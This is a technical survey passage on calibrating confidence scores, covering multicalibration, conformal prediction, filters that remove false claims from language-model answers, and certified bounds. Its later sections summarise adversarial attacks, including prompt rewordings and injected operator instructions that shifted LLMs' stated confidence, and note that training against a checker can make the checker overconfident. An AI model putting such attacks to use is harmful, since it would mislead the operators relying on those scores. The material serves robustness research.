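Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration on four small open models and six sets of questions. Prompts lack the ready-made groups that demographic data usually have, so the researchers formed groups in two ways. They clustered prompts with similar meanings, and they had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

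The plain patching algorithm had a higher mean squared error than ordinary calibration on all six sets. It overfitted because some of its corrections relied on very few answers. A revised version corrected more answers at a time and stopped when the error on separate data stopped falling. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, its mean squared error was 0.225, compared with 0.230 for ordinary calibration and 0.305 for the raw scores. The improvement was often larger within subjects. In medicine, for example, the root-mean-square calibration error was 0.08 with the revised algorithm and 0.23 with ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration did better in four of the 16 subjects, including religion and political science.

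In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people. They then split the biographies into separate claims and scored each one. They formed 77 overlapping groups from one or two attributes of the person, such as sex.

In one test on Llama's claims, each claim's score was the share of repeated biographies that contained it. After ordinary calibration, the mean squared calibration error was 0.00022 overall but 0.058 in the worst group, about 263 times as high. As root-mean-square errors, these are 0.015 and 0.24. Adding the groups to the calibration method reduced the worst group's mean squared error to 0.006. Noise can't explain much of the original gap. It would make the worst of 77 group estimates somewhat high, but the 0.006 is also the worst of 77. The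 method with groups also did slightly better across all claims.

Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on how a model reasons. They gave four sets of questions to Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A second model, Gemma4-31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about that reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered more than one answer.

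The paper illustrates the benefit with MMLU questions on computer security. After calibration by topic, answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The sample is small, with 53 answers in the more accurate group and, judging by the percentages, about 34 in the other. This case was also selected as an illustration, so a typical gap may be smaller.

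The full results cover thousands of answers. The next table compares four ways of calibrating the same initial scores. The worst-topic figures are root-mean-square calibration errors, calculated from the squared errors in the paper.

| Question set | Measure | No groups | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Brier score | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| | Worst topic | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
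| MMLU-Pro | Brier score | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| | Worst topic | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | Brier score | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| | Worst topic | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| PopQA | Brier score | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| | Worst topic | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Using both kinds of group gave the lowest Brier score on every set, 4.5% to 15% below topic groups alone. It didn't consistently improve the worst topic, where errors of 0.17 to 0.31 remained. Part of this error is sampling noise, since the smallest topics had only a few dozen test answers spread over ten score levels. Even so, these errors are much too large for a threshold of 0.99 or above.

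Like plain calibration, calibration within groups depends on new questions resembling the marked ones. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of the questions in PopQA, which asks for short factual answers. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the corrections on PopQA and applied them to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.269 with both kinds of group, worse than the 0.233 for the uncorrected scores. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees do not hold for prompts written by an adversary.

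### Groups that nobody named

The main objection to multicalibration is that someone has to name the dangerous group beforehand. In the computer-security example, the topic was on the list, but the score was still wrong by 26 points for the answers with divided reasoning. It would be even harder to anticipate the one variant of a spatial puzzle that most models failed. Researchers have three main replies.

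One approach is to include so many groups that the dangerous one is probably among them. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by a combination of four. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which here is about 18. Running time grows much faster, in proportion to the number of groups, because the basic algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues checks them one by one. They also prove that any faster method would amount to solving a known learning problem, finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance whenever a given class of rules contains one that predicts well. Adding more groups also doesn't tighten the loose tolerance for rare groups.

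Another reply is that errors may leave traces in data the system already produces, even if nobody has named the group. The reasoning groups provide some evidence for this, since using them alone, without topic labels, reduced the worst topic's error on all four question sets. But they can only catch errors that show in the text. If a model reasons smoothly to a wrong answer, the ten questions may not detect the error.

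*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) works out when an unnamed group is safe. It concerns language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer, and that may favour longer answers or those from their own model family. The method calibrates the judge's confidence using a numerical representation of the text. The paper proves a limit on the remaining error in any group, and one term of that limit is a product of two quantities:

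(judge's error that the representation misses) · (group membership that the representation misses).

An unnamed group can therefore be safe even if the representation doesn't identify its members, as long as it captures the pattern of the judge's errors. If it does neither, there may be no protection. The paper constructs a judge that always reports 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated overall, although the true rate in one group can be as extreme as 0 or 1. Naming the group eliminates the product of these two shortfalls, leaving only a calibration error that the engineer can control, though the bound on that error is also looser for rare groups.

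The third reply is to search the errors for patterns. The audit by Dey and colleagues does this with features that someone has chosen. One can also train a second model to predict where the first will fail. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues did this in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) for a program that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $80,000 a year. They trained a decision tree on equal numbers of the program's right and wrong predictions, and their best tree told the two apart 66% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Rare failures are even harder to find because random samples contain so few of them.

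Multicalibration therefore works best against dangers that an operator can describe and has plenty of data on, such as errors at a hospital with different scanners or in a language the model handles badly. The replies make it more likely that calibration will also cover an unnamed group, but all of them can miss a danger that is both rare and invisible in the available features.

### Telling people about similar cases

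A system's record within a group can also be shown directly to the person deciding whether to trust it. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They report that stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but giving its record on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident and wrong.

The evidence comes from the earlier income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, in which 272 members of the public each judged 40 people's incomes. One set of participants worked alone, and the others saw the program's predictions with different kinds of information about those predictions. The researchers picked the cases so that the program was right on exactly 80%. One kind of information was the program's record on similar cases. To provide it, the researchers used the decision tree to sort cases into groups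 and showed how often the program had been right in each.

| What participants saw | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and record on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

Only the last two results were significantly better than working without AI. The record on similar cases beat overall accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that it is better. It also didn't outperform a plain confidence score.

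The claim about confident errors is also stronger than the original results support. The researchers arranged for the program to be wrong on eight cases. On four of them, both the confidence score and the record on similar cases were misleadingly high, and participants who saw either number were more likely to follow the wrong prediction than those who saw only the prediction. They were less likely to follow it on the other four, where the number was low. Participants who saw the record followed the misleading predictions slightly less often than those who saw the confidence score, but the difference was not significant. A good record on similar cases can mislead people when a case is an exception within its group.

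An earlier experiment, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), gave people descriptions of how an AI behaves on particular subgroups. The descriptions made no difference to overall accuracy on a satellite-image task. They raised accuracy on another task, but mainly because people relied more on the AI for cases the descriptions didn't cover.

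## Coverage guarantees for individual inputs

Multicalibration makes a score reliable on average within specified groups, but a patient wants to know how far to trust the system in her own case. Conformal prediction makes guarantees without assuming anything about the model. It replaces the confidence score with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A smaller set means that the system can narrow the answer down further. The standard guarantee also holds only on average across inputs, and statisticians have proved that extending it to each input requires either further assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

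### Split conformal prediction

Engineers mostly use a version called split conformal prediction, which trains the model on one part of the labelled data and calibrates the prediction sets on the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a clinic that predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose the clinic has trained its model, has set aside nine patients with known results, and wants its prediction sets to contain the true result 80% of the time.

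1. For each of the nine patients, the clinic computes the size of the model's error in mmHg. Sorted, the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15.
2. It computes the rank k = ⌈(1 − a)(n + 1)⌉, where a is the permitted error rate, n is the number of calibration patients, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 0.8 · 10 = 8.
3. It takes the k-th smallest error, which is q = 9.
4. For a new patient, it reports every value within q of the prediction. If the model predicts a drop of 12, the interval runs from 3 to 21.

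For a question with a fixed list of answers, the engineer replaces the error with another measure of how badly an answer fits, such as 1 divided by the model's probability for that answer. The set then contains every answer whose value is at most q. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves that if those probabilities were the true ones, no other method with the same guarantee would give smaller sets on average.

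The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration patients and the new patient would not change their joint probability. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among the ten errors. It is one of the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in exactly those cases the interval contains the true value. A poor model has large errors and so gets wide intervals, but they still contain the true value 80% of the time, because the argument does not depend on the model's accuracy.

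Nine patients are too few for 95% coverage. The rank would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, and since there is no tenth error, the set must include every possible value. A finite interval requires at least 1/a − 1 calibration points, or 19 for 95% coverage.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new patients, but a clinic normally has only one calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, assuming independent draws from one population. Under that distribution, about one in five calibration sets of nine patients would give the clinic long-run coverage below 70%. With 999 patients, the standard deviation of the coverage is only 1.3 percentage points.

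### Average coverage and the individual patient

Split conformal prediction provides marginal coverage, which averages over inputs. With X for the input, Y for the true answer and C(X) for the set, this means

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − a.

The patient would like conditional coverage, which holds for her own input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − a, for every x.

In the example from Barber and colleagues, the clinic's intervals have 95% coverage overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25. If 4% of the patients are under 25, 99% coverage among the others still gives about 95% overall (0.96 · 0.99 ≈ 0.95).

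The simple procedure above makes such gaps likely because it gives everyone an interval of the same width. Responses to the drug that are hard to predict then fall outside their intervals more often. Engineers can instead scale each patient's interval to the model's predicted error for that patient. This often evens out coverage in practice, but the guarantee is still marginal, as Lee and Ren (2025) point out in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*.

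### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. If a method achieves conditional coverage for every possible population, its intervals have infinite expected length at any input whose exact value has zero probability. Exact measurements of a patient are inputs of this kind.

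The reason is that the calibration data contain no other patient with exactly this input. Outcomes may follow a smooth trend everywhere else and jump to a completely different value at this one point, and no sample would reveal it. Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this into a short proof:

1. Pick any input x and any outcome y, however implausible. Form a second population by replacing a tiny share ε of the original one with copies of the case (x, y).
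2. In the second population, y is the true outcome at x. The method has to work there too, so its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − a.
3. A sample of n cases from the second population contains one of the copies with probability at most nε. The method therefore behaves almost identically in the original population, where its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − a − nε.
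4. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the probability is at least 1 − a.

The argument applies to every y, so every possible outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − a. It also applies to every original population whose inputs do not repeat, including those with no jumps. A method that must be valid on all data therefore can't produce narrow intervals even when the data are well-behaved.

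The sets are just as uninformative when the list of possible answers is finite. Tibshirani and colleagues show that their expected size is at least (1 − a) times the number of possible answers. For a four-option question at 95% coverage, that is 3.8 options. One could do equally well by ignoring the question, listing all four options 95% of the time and listing none the other 5%.

Coverage is easier to guarantee for inputs that repeat often, since the engineer can compute a separate q for each one. Most long text prompts never repeat, however, and a prompt that is missing from the calibration data gets a prediction set containing every possible output.

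### The price of covering every subgroup

A natural compromise is to require coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share d of the population, rather than for every single input. Marginal coverage at a stricter level guarantees this. If the overall error rate is at most a · d, the error rate in every such subgroup is at most a, by the same arithmetic as for subsets of calibrated answers.

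Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better when inputs do not repeat. The expected length of its intervals is at least about that of the shortest intervals with an overall error rate of a · d, even if those come from someone who knows the whole distribution. (The exact bound also allows for methods that sometimes report an empty set, which makes little difference here.)

Guaranteeing coverage for every subgroup is demanding because one such subgroup is the patients whose outcomes fall outside their intervals. An auditor can identify this group only once the outcomes are known. But if no two patients have the same inputs, some rule based on those inputs picks out exactly these patients, and no one can tell from the data that the rule is meaningless.

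The table shows what it takes to keep the error rate at or below a = 0.05 in every subgroup. The last column assumes normally distributed errors with the same spread for everyone.

| Smallest subgroup covered | Permitted overall error rate | Fewest calibration points for a finite interval | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.05 | 19 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 199 | 2.81 |
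| 1% | 0.0005 | 1,999 | 3.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | 19,999 | 4.06 |
| 0.01% | 0.000005 | 199,999 | 4.56 |

Covering every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population therefore takes 99.5% intervals. For subgroups of one in 10,000, it takes 99.9995% intervals and at least 199,999 calibration points. With only that many points, q is the largest error in the calibration data, so a single unusual case or wrong label can set the interval width for everyone. The last column also assumes normally distributed errors. If very large errors are more common than that, the intervals widen much faster.

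If the clinic can name the subgroup and seek out its members, it needs only 19 of them for a finite 95% interval, and its other patients keep their narrower intervals.

### What further assumptions can achieve

The simplest way around the impossibility results is to name the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, as with age bands, the clinic computes a separate q for each. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute q for every sufficiently large group and give each patient the largest q among her groups.

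This produces useful intervals only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. The VC dimension measures the collection's complexity as the largest number of points for which the collection contains a group picking out each possible subset. If each group consists of the patients within some distance of a central point on ten numerical attributes, the VC dimension is 11. Getting nearly the best intervals of this kind requires a VC dimension far below d · n/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration patients and d is the smallest share of patients a group may contain. In this example, if every group contains at least 1% of patients, that means far more than 160,000 calibration patients, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. If the VC dimension is about 2n or more, the intervals can be as wide as those needed to cover every subgroup.

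Groups can also be defined by the true answer, even though the system doesn't know it when it makes its prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that tests each candidate diagnosis against past patients who had that disease. At least 95% of people with the disease then get a set that includes it. If the calibration data contain fewer than about 20 cases of a disease, every set includes it, which is safe for the patient but gives the doctor no information about that disease. The guarantee is still an average over everyone with the disease, so coverage can fall below 95% for patients with an unusual form.

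If outcomes vary smoothly, meaning that similar patients have similarly distributed outcomes, a patient's neighbours provide information about her, and coverage at each input can approach the target as the data grow. Tibshirani and colleagues note that under a stronger assumption, a linear model with normal errors of constant spread, the textbook interval has exactly the stated coverage at every input, even in small samples. That guarantee no longer holds if the assumption is false. Smoothness is doubtful for language models, since most models failed one variant of the spatial puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam* but seldom failed the other three.

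Gibbs, Cherian and Candès take another approach, based on reweighting, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). The user chooses a collection of functions f that give weights to inputs, and the method ensures that

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − a))] = 0, for every f in the collection,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 if it doesn't. With f equal to 1 everywhere, this is marginal coverage. With f equal to 1 for patients at one hospital and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage at that hospital. An f that counts elderly patients twice gives coverage in a population where they are twice as common relative to everyone else. Including every possible f would amount to conditional coverage at each input, which is impossible.

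The method satisfies the condition by replacing the single q with a threshold that varies with the input. The guarantee is exact, given a little randomisation, when the user builds the collection from a fixed, finite number of functions. Richer collections can represent any change in the mix of inputs, but the guarantee then holds only up to an error term. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that choosing a collection also requires knowing which changes to expect. In that paper's experiments, the method's sets were significantly larger than optimal, partly because of the stronger guarantee.

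*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers a simpler remedy if the user knows how much more common each kind of input has become, which is to weight the calibration cases by that change. This restores marginal coverage as long as the outcomes for a given input have not changed. Methods aimed at conditional coverage also need this correction. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), most of them assume that calibration and test inputs come from the same population, and they may lose even marginal coverage when the populations differ. The paper redesigns the weights to restore it.

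Lee and Ren relax the target. They limit an average of powers, mainly squares, of the local error rate, which varies across inputs. Squaring gives more weight to inputs with very high local error rates. If the root mean square of the local error rates is at most 5%, then at most 1% of inputs can have a local error rate of 50% or more, whereas a plain average of 5% would allow 10%. At most 0.25% of inputs can have a local error rate of 100%, compared with 5% under the plain average. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but each local rate is an average over nearby inputs, and the guarantee doesn't identify which inputs have high rates.

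### Filtering false claims out of text

A conformal set works for a short list of answers, but nobody can list every paragraph a language model might write. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead deleted doubtful claims from a single response. Software splits the response into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score. For each calibration response, whose claims someone has marked true or false, the software finds the highest score of any false claim. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would remove all the false claims from that response. The software then takes the k-th smallest of these highest scores, with k defined as before, and deletes every claim in a new response that scores at or below that value. By the ranking argument, there is a probability of at least 1 − a that the remaining text contains no false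 claim.

In tests on GPT-4 responses, the filter raised the share of responses without a false claim from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. The probability is an average over prompts, so the remaining errors can again be concentrated in one subject, such as a particular drug.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtered responses were substantially less likely to be free of errors when they were about subjects that the training data probably covered poorly. The filter also removed most of the text when they applied it to medical questions. They improved the claim scores and then let the stated probability vary by prompt so that more text would remain.

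| Filter on medical questions | Stated chance that no false claim remains | Share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 90% | 24% on average |
| Improved scores | 90% | 39% on average |
| Improved scores, probability set for each prompt | 50% to 85% | At least 70% for most prompts |

In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine. The original filter deleted nearly the whole answer to reach 90%, while the new method kept nearly all of it with a stated probability of 63%. Cherian and colleagues calibrate the stated probabilities within chosen groups of prompts, much as multicalibration does. But 63% still leaves up to a 37% chance of a false statement in medical advice, and none of these responses would meet a threshold of 0.95.

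How much text survives filtering depends mainly on discrimination. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) attributes the quality of filtered text to how well the scores identify false claims and how many false claims the response contains. A filter with perfect scores would delete only false claims, but one with weak scores has to delete many true claims to catch the last false one.

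### Newer filters

Later work has improved both the coverage and the usefulness of the text, but most of the guarantees are still averages over prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) extends its guarantee to each group in a chosen collection, assuming exchangeability. The guarantee holds even when the claim scores are poor, but less text is kept. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) samples several answers to a prompt and keeps a set of them, using a threshold that varies with the prompt. Its basic goal is for the set to contain at least one correct answer with a chosen probability, again on average over prompts, but the reader still has to work out which answers are correct.

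*IntroConformal* (2026) filters image descriptions and uses a weaker criterion, the expected share of false claims among the claims it keeps. With a 5% limit, one response in twenty could consist entirely of false claims if the others contained none. An empty response counts as having no false claims.

Deleting claims one by one causes a further problem in reasoning, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) explains that the original filter is adequate for biographies but can keep a conclusion while deleting the steps that support it. "Coherent factuality", an earlier remedy that the paper describes, requires the remaining steps to form a supported argument. It assumes that the software has an accurate record of which steps depend on which, but this may not be the case in practice.

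*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes how the model produces text instead of filtering it afterwards. The method favours complete responses whose claims score well and calibrates how strict to be. In the paper's tests, the method stayed close to the desired level of factuality and produced significantly more useful text than filtering, especially when the claims depended heavily on one another. Calibration is difficult when the model rarely or never produces a response that scores well enough, which is likely on subjects where it is least accurate.

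All these guarantees are relative to the method used to judge whether a claim is true. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) separates the score that ranks claims from the "oracle" that marks them against a reference answer, and this oracle can be a language model. If the oracle regularly accepts one kind of false claim, the calibrated filter will let such claims through with no apparent loss of coverage. Also, only false statements count as errors, so a filter that deletes a true warning about a drug interaction but keeps the recommended dose still meets its target, although the patient may be worse off than with the unfiltered answer.

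## Confidence scores under attack and under changing conditions

Every guarantee discussed so far assumes that new inputs resemble the labeled examples used for calibration. An attacker breaks this assumption deliberately, but a move to a new hospital or a change of season can also break it. All of these change which inputs reach the system, and whether its confidence scores stay calibrated depends on what determines that selection.

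### Selection by the score and by anything else

Suppose an operator has answers to several unrelated questions and passes on only one of them. Each answer has a calibrated score, the answers are independent of one another, and the operator looks only at the scores, for instance by taking the highest. Call the chosen answer's score S*. It is still calibrated:

1. Because the answers are independent, the other scores carry no information about whether a given answer is correct. Given all the scores, its chance of being correct is still its own score.
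2. The scores alone determine the choice, so given all the scores, the chosen answer is correct with probability S*.
3. Averaging over every combination of scores in which S* = s gives P(chosen answer correct | S* = s) = s.

An operator who picks the top answer out of a thousand can therefore take its score of 0.999 at face value. This changes if the choice depends on something else. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let A be 1 if the answer is chosen and 0 if it is not. By the definition of covariance, E[A · Y | s] = s · P(A = 1 | s) + Cov(A, Y | s). Dividing by the chance of being chosen gives

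P(correct | score = s, chosen) = s + Cov(A, Y | s) / P(A = 1 | s).

The score stays calibrated only if the covariance is zero. Suppose that, among answers scored 0.99, half of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones come from questions with a particular feature. If someone sends only questions with that feature, 34% of the answers scored 0.99 will be wrong.

Choosing answers by score alone can also fail if the answers are not independent. Suppose two models answer the same question, and easy and hard questions are equally common. Model 1 always gives a score of 0.8 and is right on 90% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. Model 2 gives 0.9 on easy questions and 0.7 on hard ones, and is right at exactly those rates. An operator who takes the answer with the higher score uses model 1 only on hard questions, where it is right 70% of the time despite its score of 0.8.

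Small calibration errors also matter more when a system selects the answer with the highest score. Suppose 1% of answers get scores that are 0.5 too high and above all the others, while the other scores are exact. The ECE is 0.005. But the highest-scoring of 100 independent answers has a 63% chance of being one of the overscored answers, so the ECE of the selected answers is 0.32.

An attacker who can check answers can find errors without knowing which feature predicts them. Among answers scored 0.99, finding a wrong one takes about 100 attempts on average, and the attacker can then resend the same question. The error would often recur, since most of the best model's failures in the tests by Kelly and colleagues described earlier recurred on every try.

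The formula also covers a system that developers train against a checker, a second model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, which alone would leave the checker calibrated. But it also changes the mix of answers at each score, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. For example, plausible-looking references may raise the score without making the answer right. Answers with such references then become more common at high scores, and if they are wrong more often than other answers with the same score, the checker becomes overconfident. Training can also push scores into a previously rare range, where developers had few marked answers to test calibration. Developers therefore need to mark a new sample of answers from the trained system.

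### Attacks on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that small changes to images can make a classifier's confidence scores unreliable without changing any of its predicted labels. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice the problem.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The attacks changed pixel values by at most 8/255 of their range for CIFAR-10 and 3/255 for ImageNet. Some of the models had been through adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples.

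| Images | Training | ECE without attack | Highest ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 9.0% | 14.3% |

Adversarial training limited the increase but worsened calibration on ordinary images. One attack that raised the confidence of every prediction even lowered the ECE of the adversarially trained ImageNet model from 9.0% to 0.9%, presumably because that model was underconfident before the attack. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that the inputs are unaltered.

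Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, showed that an attack that leaves every predicted label unchanged can raise the ECE of a classifier with accuracy q and K classes to at most 1 − q/K. The ECE reaches this limit when every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has the minimum confidence of 1/K. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and 10 classes, the limit is 0.91. At that limit, under the threshold rule, all of the classifier's errors would go out without review, and all of its correct answers would go to review.

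Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that sets interest rates from predicted chances of default. The lender takes unexpected losses if the scores understate risk and loses customers if they overstate it. An attacker may also just want to stop the service, since an operator who sees calibration collapse may have to withdraw the model.

### Attacks on a language model's stated confidence

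Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to a prompt could lower a language model's stated confidence. Their questions covered medicine, common misconceptions, and multi-step reasoning. They ran most of the tests on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with checks on two larger models. All four models are now several generations old.

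The table gives average results for one attack that altered the wording of the question while limiting the change in meaning.

| Models | Mean fall in confidence | Share of questions with a fall | Mean fall on those questions | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% |
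| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 11.1 points | 13.3% |

Another attack added text to the operator's standing instructions, so it affected every later question. In the worst case, this lowered Llama 3 8B's mean confidence by 29.5 points. The average drop was 10.3 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These attacks only lowered confidence. Under a threshold rule, that sends more answers to review, which costs money but is usually safe. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence, which they expected to have less effect because the models were already so confident.

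Attacks that were not aimed at confidence had a less dramatic effect, but one more worrying for safety. They reduced accuracy but moved the stated confidence by at most 5%, so many of the new errors would have passed the same threshold as before. The researchers also deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. Answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Much of the apparent stability of stated confidence therefore comes from its failure to respond when the model loses information it needs to answer.

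The defences did little to help. Two of them reworded or randomly altered each prompt before it reached the model. They barely reduced the effect of the attack, and they changed the stated confidence on 34% to 100% of harmless prompts, depending on the defence, the question set and the prompting method. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the attacked ones in most tests.

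### Certified bounds through random noise

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. A certified bound, by contrast, is a proof that no change to the input within a stated range can move the score by more than a stated amount. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used method for proving such bounds for large image classifiers.

A smoothed classifier reads many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and computes the share p of copies that receive a given label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance of at most r, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to pixel values. The noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so p cannot change very much. For normally distributed noise, the new share is at least

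Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula does not depend on the network, because it assumes the worst possible classifier with share p on the original image. The table uses σ = 0.5.

| Share p on the original image | Lowest share at r = 0.25 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.611 | 0.236 |
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.908 | 0.628 |
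| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.862 |

These distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so an attacker with r = 0.5 who spreads the change evenly can shift each number by 0.009, or about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. More noise gives a stronger bound but hides more of the image. The bound also takes a lot of computation, since the operator has to estimate p by sampling. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image.

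The bound limits how far a score can move, and it protects a wrong answer with a share of 0.999 as much as a right one with the same share. Certification therefore only stops an attacker from creating new confident errors through small changes to inputs that the system handles correctly, and does not detect the confident errors that the system already makes.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues turn bounds on single scores into a bound on calibration. They assume a proof that no attack can change the predicted label or move a score outside its lower and upper limits. The highest possible Brier score is then easy to compute, because it occurs when the attacker moves the score of every right answer to its lower limit and the score of every wrong answer to its upper limit.

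The highest ECE is harder to find. In the first section's example, five answers have a confidence score of 0.9 and five have 0.4. The next table compares the ECE after two attacks that can move each score by up to 0.1, using either two wide bins divided at 0.6 or bins narrow enough to separate all the different scores.

| Scores | Brier score | ECE, wide bins | ECE, narrow bins |
|---|---|---|---|
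| Original | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Right answers 0.1 lower, wrong answers 0.1 higher | 0.313 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Every 0.9 becomes 1.0, every 0.4 becomes 0.3 | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With wide bins, the attack that maximises the Brier score lowers the ECE, because the changes to right and wrong answers partly cancel within each bin. With narrow bins, the same attack separates right answers from wrong ones and more than triples the ECE. Finding the worst-case ECE requires choosing both a bin for every answer and a score within that bin. Emde and colleagues use a numerical search, which may stop short of the true maximum. Their figure for the ECE is therefore an approximation and could be too low, while their limit on the Brier score is exact for the given score limits.

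They also fine-tuned models on images that an attack had altered to damage calibration. The CIFAR-10 results below come from models whose certified accuracy is close to the highest at each distance. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly and provably still would after any change up to that distance.

| Distance r | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, better of two calibration trainings |
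|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helped at the larger distances, but the ECE could still reach 41%, which is far too high for any strict threshold. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. These figures are averages over test images, so, as with ordinary calibration, errors in a subset can be worse.

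Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, applied the idea to medical images and called their work exploratory. For each range of confidence scores, their bound adds up three quantities:

(calibration error measured on clean images) + (margin for sampling error) + L · r,

where L is an estimate of how steeply confidence changes with the image. They used r = 0.1 and 11 sets of images, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinas. On data that resembled the calibration images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges for the two smallest vision transformers and in 95% to 99% for an older type of network. On three sets whose test images differed from the calibration images, the older network's figure fell to between 23% and 57%.

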